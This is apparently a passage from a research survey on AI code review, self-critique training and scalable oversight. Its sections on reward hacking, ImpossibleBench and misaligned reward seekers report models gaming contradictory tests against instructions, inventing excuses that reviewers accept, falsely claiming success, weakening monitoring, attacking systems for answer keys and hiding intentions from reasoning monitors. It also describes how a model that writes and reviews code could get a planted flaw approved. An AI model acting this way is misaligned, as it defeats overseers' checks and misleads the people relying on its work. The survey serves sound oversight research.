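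*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study from outside the two companies, found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The 16.6% is far below OpenAI's figure of about 50%, but OpenAI counts any code change that follows a comment, while this study counts suggestions that end up in the code.

People do not judge review comments reliably. In her talk, Trębacz said that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She said she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right.

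### Critiques of critiques

If checking a comment can take an hour, a person might want a second critic to check the first. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed repeating this step as often as necessary. They hypothesized that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. If so, a person who could not review a difficult program might be able to judge the critics' arguments about it.

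They tested the idea on exam questions with 32 participants who had bachelor's degrees. At the first level, a participant answered a multiple-choice question. At the second, another participant read two such answers and wrote a critique that ended in their own answer. At the third, someone read the two answers and two critiques and did the same. Each level uses more people's work than the one before, so for a fair comparison, several people vote at the lower levels to make the total effort about equal. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

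| Exam | One person answering | Vote among answers, equal effort | Vote among critiques, equal effort | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual patterns | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Compared with a vote among critiques, which takes the same effort, the extra level gained four points in mathematics and less than three in every other exam. Each exam had 64 questions, so three points is about two questions. The gain looks larger when the last column is compared with the first.

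In a second experiment, participants judged the work of models that outperformed them on the exams. On hard mathematics questions, participants working alone got 43.8% right, and the model Qwen2.5-72B got 63.3%. Participants who read the model's answers and chose between them or rejected both got 68.8%. Also reading the model's critiques raised this to 70.3%, but adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6%. On an English exam with the same model, participants got 67.2% with answers alone, 64.1% with critiques added, and 71.9% with critiques of the critiques as well. People gained a lot from seeing the model's work and sometimes improved on it, but the critiques and the critiques of critiques had no consistent effect.

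Models were worse than people at critiquing critiques, and mostly struggled to improve on their own first answers. Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time when both answers it was criticising were wrong. This is a serious problem for code review, because every review the next critic reads can miss the same bug. With an exam question, somebody may already have given the one right answer. Trębacz's hour of investigation is also evidence against the idea that checking a critique of code is always easier than writing one. Wen and colleagues didn't test code, and none of their critics was trying to mislead anyone.

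### How many real bugs current reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), by Yang, He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, reports the most informative recent test of AI reviewers on real code. The researchers collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, while the other half had got past review and were found later. AI reviewers then examined the original pull requests without being told that they contained bugs.

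The best agent used Claude Opus 5. Its five most serious findings included the known bug in 71.9% of cases, at a cost of about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, reached 47.7%. At that rate of improvement, the newest models probably do better. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which are the ones that matter most to an overseer. Agents found severe bugs more easily than minor ones. Compared with agents, people did relatively worse on severe bugs and better on problems that make code hard to maintain.

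This is much stronger evidence of ability than the comment counts from OpenAI and Anthropic, because it includes bugs that careful people missed. But it measures only recall. Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request, and the benchmark does not grade findings that do not match the known bug. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody found.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 tasks from two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also had more trouble with large changes and with bug fixes, perhaps because the agents focused on whether the fix worked. Some failures occurred because agents relied on a misleading description or code comment. These were presumably honest mistakes, but a saboteur could write misleading text on purpose.

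The researchers also estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They reach this figure by addition. People had caught half of the bugs by construction, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half:

```
0.50 + 0.50 × 0.642 = 0.821
```

No team of people and agents produced this result. The sum assumes that people who read the agent's report would still find everything they find alone and would accept every correct finding in the report.

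### Where reviewers look when they have help

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt the first assumption. In its experiment, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Some developers worked alone, some started from a review by GPT-4, and a third group received a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the developers that it was automatic.

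Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Developers in both groups that were given a review looked mostly at the places it pointed out and searched less elsewhere.

A current reviewer would point out more of the serious problems, but the change in readers' attention would probably remain, because it also appeared with the review that missed nothing. Following a complete review does no harm, but if a review misses a third of the bugs, readers who look only where it points will miss them too, including some they would have found alone.

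Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed human-written code that was falsely labeled as written by a language model. They looked at long or complex code for longer when it had the label, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough review.

AI reviewers clearly find serious bugs that people miss, but no comparable trial has yet directly tested how well people judge code with help from current models. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled and field studies of reviewers' fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) among the research still needed.

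### Over-reliance and the review bottleneck

People may also stop reading the code because there is so much of it. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, the typical change grew by 106% in lines of code and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

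Companies have responded by having AI do more of the review. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* describes research at one mid-sized company, where the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI-written ones increased. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. In popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment.

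The AI reviewer often comes from the same company as the agent that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that one AI agent had written and another had reviewed, and in 84% of them the same product did both. Such cases are still a minority of all agent-written pull requests on GitHub. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones.

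*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it seems to come largely from heavy users of automation. People reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that submit them in bulk.

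Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee, and they want developers to treat the reviewer as support for their own judgement. In her talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see this over-reliance, though the number of problems that slipped through suggested that the effect was still small.

That advice is hard to follow when people have three times as much code to read. Ignoring it may not lead to more ordinary bugs, and could lead to fewer if an agent alone finds more than a hurried person does. The greater loss is protection against a model that works against its overseers. When one model both writes and reviews the code, a human reader may be the only check that doesn't depend on that model. If the reader approves whatever the model approves, the model can plant a flaw and get it accepted by approving it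 in review.

AI review has also not clearly freed people to read more carefully. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. This is a correlation, and the busiest teams may have been the most likely to adopt AI review. The developers preferred changes in how teams work, such as having developers run an AI review on their own code and fix what it finds before asking a colleague to look.

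In the same survey, 71% of developers said that they now focus more on higher-level concerns when reviewing, such as a change's design and purpose. This division of work makes sense if the main danger is that an agent has misunderstood what someone wanted, since a person is well placed to notice, for example, that a median function should average the two middle values. But a saboteur would more likely hide a weakness in the low-level details, which developers are now leaving to the AI reviewer.

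## Training on critiques and test results

Every run of a self-correction loop produces drafts, critiques, revisions and test results, which developers can use to train the model. The trained model may then write better programs even outside the loop. This is the most direct way that work on critique improves coding ability. Training on this data can also teach a model to game the tests.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. For code, one round goes as follows:

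1. The model writes a draft, receives feedback and revises the draft, as in any self-correction loop.
2. A test suite runs on the revision and produces a score, called the reward.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the drafts, critiques or revisions that led to high rewards become more likely.

Only the second step measures anything about the code, so a fault that the tests miss has no effect on the reward.

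### Teaching a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train the intrinsic self-correction that prompting had mostly failed to produce. Their method, SCoRe, gives a model two attempts at each problem and, between them, only a general instruction to look for mistakes. The model's input never includes the correct answers or test results, but the training algorithm uses them to compute the reward.

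Rewarding correct second attempts did not work on its own. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, because the model learned to write the best first draft it could and then leave it alone. On the training problems, that strategy can score as well as real revision. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a stage that improved second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. They then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for progress. If r1 and r2 are the scores of the two attempts (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the reward, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, is:

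```
reward = r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1)
```

With α = 2, a model receives a reward of 3 for repairing a wrong draft, 2 for getting both attempts right, 0 for getting both wrong and −1 for breaking a right draft. The model could therefore score higher by deliberately writing a wrong first draft and then fixing it. The results show no clear sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy rose by about seven points on mathematics and fell by only about one on HumanEval. Still, a reward that looks sensible can favour behaviour its designers did not want.

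SCoRe training raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro's second attempts on HumanEval from 56.7% to 64.6%. The repair rate rose from 17% to 32%, and the damage rate fell from 9% to 6%. Kumar and colleagues also trained the model to imitate a fixed collection of repairs. That version was nearly as good as SCoRe at fixing another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. As with self-attribution bias, testing the model only on someone else's code would not have revealed the problem.

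*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) added execution feedback. The model had up to three attempts at each programming-contest problem and saw the results of a few public tests after each failure. Once it passed those tests or ran out of attempts, its final program was also run on a larger private set. The model received a reward of 1 if that program passed every test and −1 if it failed any, with a small penalty for responses that contained no valid code.

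Training raised the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from 27.5% to 40.1% on CodeContests, a set of contest problems. Gehring and colleagues found that before training, the loop was barely better than three independent drafts (27.4% against 26.2%), much as in other experiments with models of that period. After training, it was almost ten points better (40.1% against 30.3%). When they gave the trained model feedback from an unrelated problem, its repairs became much less reliable, so it had learned to use the content of the feedback on its program. Given ten runs per problem, however, it solved nearly as many problems with the irrelevant feedback, so some of the benefit came from having more tries.

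The private tests also guarded against test gaming, because a reward based only on the public tests would encourage a model to copy the expected answers from the feedback into its next draft.

### Rewarding the critic

A developer can also train a separate critic and leave the generator unchanged. Critiques are hard to judge directly, so Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, judged them by the revisions they led to. In their method, CTRL, the critic comments on a program, a fixed generator revises it once, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

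Whether a revision succeeds depends partly on luck and on the difficulty of the problem. CTRL therefore samples several critiques of the same program and compares their rewards:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose two of eight critiques lead to a passing program. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successful critiques get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training makes critiques like the successful ones more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and that program contributes nothing to the critic's training.

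The generator and the untrained critic were both Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters. First drafts solved 7.88% of the CodeContests problems. One revision raised this to 8.36% with the untrained critic's comments and to 11.76% with the trained critic's. Five rounds with the trained critic raised it to 16.24%. The set has only 165 problems, so the first round with the trained critic added about six solved problems. Gains on two easier benchmarks were smaller, about three points on one and one point on the other.

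The trained critic also raised the CodeContests score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.61% to 23.03% in one round. Xie and colleagues call this evidence for scalable oversight, because a weaker model improved a stronger one's work. The evidence is weaker on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, where GPT-4o did slightly better with the trained critic than with none, but better still with the untrained one.

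For an overseer, the critic's ability to tell passing programs from failing ones is more interesting. Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues trained the critic to imitate critiques written with access to test results. This raised the F1 score of its verdicts, weighting passing and failing programs equally, from 61.2 to 68.6, but its critiques led to no more working programs than the untrained critic's. Reinforcement learning then produced nearly all of the gain in working programs but raised the verdict score only to 69.1, so critiques can become much better at producing working code while the critic's verdicts hardly improve.

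### Critique as practice for programming

By 2025, rewarding models for passing tests had become a standard way to train them to code. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced a fifth of this training with critique problems, in which the model reasoned about another model's program and gave a verdict of true or false. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. On the remaining problems, the model wrote programs, and the reward was the share of tests they passed.

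A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 54.2% on LiveCodeBench before training, 56.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 59.0% after a mixture of reinforcement learning and critique training. Ruan and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of the model to keep, so those scores may be slightly too high. Averaged over all their coding benchmarks, the scores were 44.8%, 45.7% and 47.2%. Training only on critique lowered the coding average slightly, to 44.5%. The mixture also improved results on logic puzzles that involved no code.

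Ruan and colleagues then tested whether the model could use its skill at critiquing to choose among finished programs. The model wrote ten programs for each problem and judged each one 64 times, and they selected the program with the most favourable verdicts. This did not improve the model's score. They conclude that practice at critiquing had made the model reason more carefully before it answered, but had not made it a reliable judge of finished programs.

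This is a clear case of critique training improving coding ability. A higher share of the model's first drafts was correct, but its approval of a finished program did not help in choosing a better one. The labels also suited training better than oversight. To allow for correct programs that ran too slowly, Ruan and colleagues labelled a program true if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A program that failed one test in ten would count as correct, and a model that pointed out the failure would get no reward.

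### Training critics without a better teacher

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents its method, SCRIT, as a contribution to scalable oversight. SCRIT is meant to improve a critic when no stronger model or better-informed person is available to teach it. Yang and colleagues' survey of self-improvement starts from the same problem but treats it as an obstacle to further gains in capability, as the "late-stage capabilities" argument does.

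SCRIT covers mathematics and science problems, where the model Qwen2.5-72B tended to approve flawed solutions when it had nothing to compare them with. Tang and colleagues therefore showed it a correct reference solution to the same problem while it criticised and corrected a flawed one. The model then checked its own correction without the reference, and the researchers discarded critiques whose corrections failed. They then trained the model to produce the remaining critiques without seeing a reference.

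The trained model turned 50.0% of deliberately wrong solutions into right ones, up from 39.7%. In a test closer to self-correction, where it reviewed solutions it had written before training, the share that were right after correction rose only slightly, from 61.7% to 62.9%.

Tang and colleagues argue that SCRIT stays within scalable oversight because nobody has to supply correct critiques. But it needs problems with known answers, and the hard case for oversight is work whose correctness nobody can establish. The method also produced less training data as problems became harder. About 92% of critiques passed the check on school mathematics, but only 27% did on olympiad problems. It would be a real advance for oversight if a critic trained on checkable problems became reliable on uncheckable ones. SCRIT's benchmarks cannot test this because they also rely on known answers.

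### What a rewarded critique can leave out

An overseer wants a critique to be true, be checkable and cover every serious fault, but a reward like CTRL's depends only on whether the next program passes. The table shows how such a reward would score four possible critiques, three of the faulty median function and one of a harder program.

| Critique | Revision | Reward | What a human reader learns |
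|---|---|---|---|
| "For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, but the median is 2.5." | Passes | 1 | A specific fault that anyone can check |
| "Use Python's standard median function instead." | Passes | 1 | Nothing about what was wrong |
| "Even-length lists give wrong answers, and an empty list crashes it." | Passes | 1 | Both faults, though no test covers the second |
| "This approach is wrong for some inputs, and I can't see how to fix it." | Fails | 0 | A true warning not to use the program |

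The first three critiques get the same reward, so the reward does not favour the more informative ones. The last critique might be the most useful to an overseer, but it gets no reward because the generator could not act on it. A critic can also get the reward by solving the problem itself and giving the generator the answer.

Some of CTRL's results fit this concern. The trained critic prompted larger rewrites than the untrained one, and larger rewrites are often harder for a person to review. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of first drafts. The main experiments measured programs and verdicts, so they don't show whether the critiques helped anyone make a decision. Critiques that produce good revisions will often be informative too, since naming the fault is one of the best ways to get it fixed, but the reward encourages informative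 critiques only when they help the generator.

CriticGPT's training came closer to what an overseer needs because contractors who knew about a planted bug ranked the critiques. Such rankings are expensive, and people can prefer a persuasive critique to an accurate one. One way to handle these conflicting demands is to separate the training checks from the released reviewer, as OpenAI did.

### When the tests contradict the task

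A test score alone doesn't show whether a model did the task or gamed the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated the two by altering the tests for existing coding tasks so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the written description. For example, if the task is to return the median, an altered test might require 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The researchers instructed models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions.

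One version of the benchmark changes a single expected value in the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they came from SWE-bench, where a model works in a real project with many files, but only 2.9% when they came from LiveCodeBench, where it writes one self-contained program. Another version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so the two cannot both be right. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in this version, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

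Following a test over a conflicting description could often be defended, because the description may be out of date. This defence would be fair if the instructions had not covered such conflicts or the model had reported the conflict. It is less convincing when the model has instructions to stop, and weaker still when two tests contradict each other.

The rates also apply only to tasks that can't be passed honestly. If one task in 50 has a faulty test and a model games half of those, only 1% of all tasks would produce a gamed pass. However, the team would have no warning of these failures, because the model would have passed the tests meant to catch them.

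*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews later results from more realistic settings. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. "Reward hacking" means scoring well in an unintended way, and test gaming is one form of it. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. It found such behaviour that was flagrant or had serious consequences in nearly 2% of the sessions.

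It is unclear whether more capable models game tests more often. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they do, except among Claude models, where newer ones cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models gamed less overall.

### What reduced the gaming

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much several changes affected the rate. The figures below are for tasks with contradictory tests.

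| Change | Model and tasks | Gamed before | Gamed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3, LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
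| Several submissions with feedback | Average of models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

Stricter instructions nearly eliminated gaming in one setting and barely reduced it in another. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in which they failed altogether. The gaming rate was 80% with the original prompt and still 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat. It rose to 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods the task's designer intended. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked on one kind of task will work on another.

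An explicit option to give up helped the OpenAI models much more, although it did little for Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues had already told models to stop if a test was wrong, but the loop kept prompting them for another submission. The new option ended the task as soon as a model reported a problem. It reduced performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks only a little, and it gave the person in charge a useful report that something was wrong with the tests.

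The last row of the table covers self-correction, where models could resubmit after failed tests. This raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the rate of gaming on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. The same feedback helped models finish honest work and gave them more chances to cheat. The two increases can't meaningfully be subtracted from each other because they come from different tasks.

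Restricting access to the tests also reduced gaming. Hiding the tests from models nearly eliminated it but lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them preserved that performance and prevented one common kind of cheating, though not others. Rogero reports general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce gaming, but also describes agents that looked for another way to game the tests when developers blocked the first.

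Model reviewers were a less reliable remedy. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read records of the gamed attempts, they caught 86–89% on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, a model said it had followed the faulty test to keep older code working, and the reviewer accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented this explanation or misunderstood the task, but either way it got a wrong program past review.

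### From gamed tests to other misconduct

Training reinforces gaming when it earns a high reward, and the effects can spread well beyond tests. According to Rogero, Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so someone who judged such a model by chatting with it could miss the problem.

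In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) followed this up at a larger scale by training a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, which the model never did before this training. Yet it seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They describe the model as pursuing a high score on the task in front of it. In August 2026, METR reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI agents that had broken into the website Hugging Face, finding that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

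Qi and colleagues trained their model on environments chosen for their flaws, so the experiment shows what heavy reward hacking can do but not how often ordinary training has this effect. They consider reward hacking a plausible contributor to recent security incidents but call that conclusion tentative. In a 2026 assessment of such incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and said that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

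A model may also learn to reason about how its work is checked without successfully gaming the checks. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's training before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about grading and oversight, including whether hidden tests might catch it, while successful reward hacking stayed very rare. A low rate of gaming is therefore a good sign about the code, but the model may be behaving well because it expects someone to check.

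Changing the instructions given during training can limit how far misconduct spreads. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable or expected, so that it learns to follow an instruction instead of defying one. Rogero calls this one of the more successful remedies, though researchers do not fully understand why it works and have found gaps in it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes experiments on models trained in narrow bad habits, such as writing insecure code. Adding an instruction to the training data that described the model as a malicious assistant made broader misconduct much less common afterwards. But the models kept the narrow habit even without the instruction, and that habit may be the main danger for someone relying on the code.

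### What an overseer can use

Training against tests is a long search for ways to pass them, and some of those ways rely on faults in the tests. A developer who reads the gamed solutions can learn which tests are wrong, which are too easy to exploit and which excuses a reviewer accepts. An overseer can't learn this kind of thing from SCoRe's eight-point gain on HumanEval, but can from the rates in *ImpossibleBench*, which Zhong and colleagues obtained without training a model. Teams can apply the method to their own projects by altering a sample of tests and counting how often their coding agent passes.

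Developers naturally want to train against whatever they find, which can create problems. Removing an exploitable test is usually a clear improvement. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it is riskier, because this also rewards the model for gaming the test in ways the monitor misses. Rogero cites an OpenAI experiment in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Fewer reports of misconduct could therefore mean that the model had become either more honest or better at concealment. To tell which, a developer needs at least one good check that was not used in training.

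## Whether a safety benefit can be measured apart from coding skill

A critic built on a better model will usually find more bugs, but the same model will usually write better code too. Anyone who calls the improved bug-finding a safety benefit has to separate it from this general improvement. In 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed testing safety benchmarks by checking whether scores rise with general capabilities across many models. If they do, a developer can raise the score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress.

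### How the correlation method works

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differed most:

```
capabilities score = w1 × (score on benchmark 1) + ...
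                     + w12 × (score on benchmark 12)
```

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the differences. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' scores.

They then compared each safety benchmark with the capabilities score using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If n models have no tied ranks and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is:

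```
ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))
```

Here is an invented example with five models and two safety benchmarks, where rank 1 is the most capable or the safest.

| Model | Capabilities rank | Rank on benchmark X | d² | Rank on benchmark Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
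| Sum | | | 4 | | 36 |

For X, ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, so the more capable models mostly score as safer. For Y, ρ is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, so the more capable models mostly score as less safe.

Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages and count anything below 40% as low. The general benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Two datasets used in oversight research had higher correlations with the capabilities score, at 77.7% for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 88.8% for QuALITY (questions about long passages). The correlation was −66.8% for a test of sycophancy (repeating the answer a user prefers) and −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games. More capable models tended to behave worse on those two tests.

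### What the correlation does not show

Ren and colleagues conclude from the figures for GPQA and QuALITY that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving general capabilities. This fits the argument, described earlier, that oversight is late-stage capabilities work. The opposing argument is that without scalable oversight nobody could spot subtly malicious code from a superhuman system. Ren and colleagues list the reply that robust vulnerability detectors could catch such code instead. But a detector that returns a verdict on code is a verifier, so building one would be much the same work as scalable oversight.

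The correlations describe only how well models answer the questions unaided, whereas an oversight experiment would measure how often a person who doesn't know the answer reaches it with a model's help. None of the benchmarks tested how well a model critiques code, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

A correlation across models is also a poor measure of what a method adds to any one of them. Suppose reviewers built on three successive models catch 40%, 55% and 70% of bugs, and a new training method adds ten percentage points to each. The correlation between capability and catch rate stays the same, even though the training has an effect that model size doesn't explain.

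Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. They doubt that researchers would keep to a rule of holding the model constant, because researchers have drifted away from such rules before and a popular benchmark creates pressure to raise the score by any means. This is a good reason to distrust developers' announcements, but it does not count against an experiment that does hold the model constant.

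In a comment on the forum post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a reader called shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so a correlation between capability and safety may reflect how developers happened to build past models. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and might not hold for later models. According to the post, sycophancy may become more closely tied to capability, as truthfulness did.

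The post also argues that safety problems which correlate strongly with capabilities will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers can leave them to others. This holds if the test stays fixed, but the code under review changes as the models that write it improve, and their remaining bugs may be harder to find. Each new reviewing model can score higher on an old set of bugs yet miss as many as before in code written by new models. Reviewing skill may therefore depend heavily on capability and still be inadequate for oversight.

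### Newer studies of safety benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for avoiding needless refusals were exceptions. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as expected, because a model that refuses everything never helps with a harmful request but also refuses harmless ones.

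Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks in pairs and found that sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. GPQA and QuALITY are multiple-choice tests, as are many of the general benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, so the shared format may explain part of their high correlations.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to code review. One of its benchmarks, R-Judge, has a model read records of what AI agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe records caught and the share of safe records passed. They correlated at only 0.16 with the share of safe records passed. Models with higher MMLU scores were therefore better at recognising danger but hardly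 better at avoiding false alarms, so whether reviewing is "just capability" depends on whether one counts missed dangers or false alarms.

R-Judge's usual score, F1, hides this difference. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a reviewer that labels every record unsafe has an F1 score of:

```
2π / (1 + π)
```

When π is 0.527, that value is 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. An apparent trade-off between two safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was only 0.02 when they compared 18.

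*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. This fits the distinction Ren and colleagues cautiously draw between what models know and how they behave. A test of whether models recognise ethical considerations had an 82.2% correlation with capabilities, while their tests of behaviour had negative correlations. A code reviewer needs both knowledge and the right tendencies. Its ability to recognise flaws probably improves with scale, but self-attribution bias can stop it from reporting them.

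### Code security as a test case

Researchers can separate the two effects more directly in code security by running two kinds of tests on the same program. Functional tests check whether the program does its job, and security tests check whether an attack on it succeeds. The earlier median program that used `eval` would pass the functional tests but fail the security tests.

*INDICT* (Le, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction by using two critics to review generated code. One checks only for security risks, and the other checks only whether the code does what the user wanted. The critics discuss the draft, using web search and a code interpreter, and the generator revises it based on a summary of their discussion. This process happens before the code runs and again afterward, when the critics can see the results.

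With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the share of safe outputs rose from 78.2% to 90.9%. A GPT model judged the new outputs more helpful in 81.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. The strongest competing methods, also given instructions to consider both security and helpfulness, reached about 87% on safety and 71% on helpfulness.

Le and colleagues came closer to separating the effects in an experiment with another model, Command R, in which they removed the search tools and turned the critics on and off.

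| Critics used | Safe outputs | Judged more helpful than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Security critic, before running the code | 76.6% | 51.4% |
| Helpfulness critic, before running the code | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Both critics, before and after running it | 81.8% | 68.9% |

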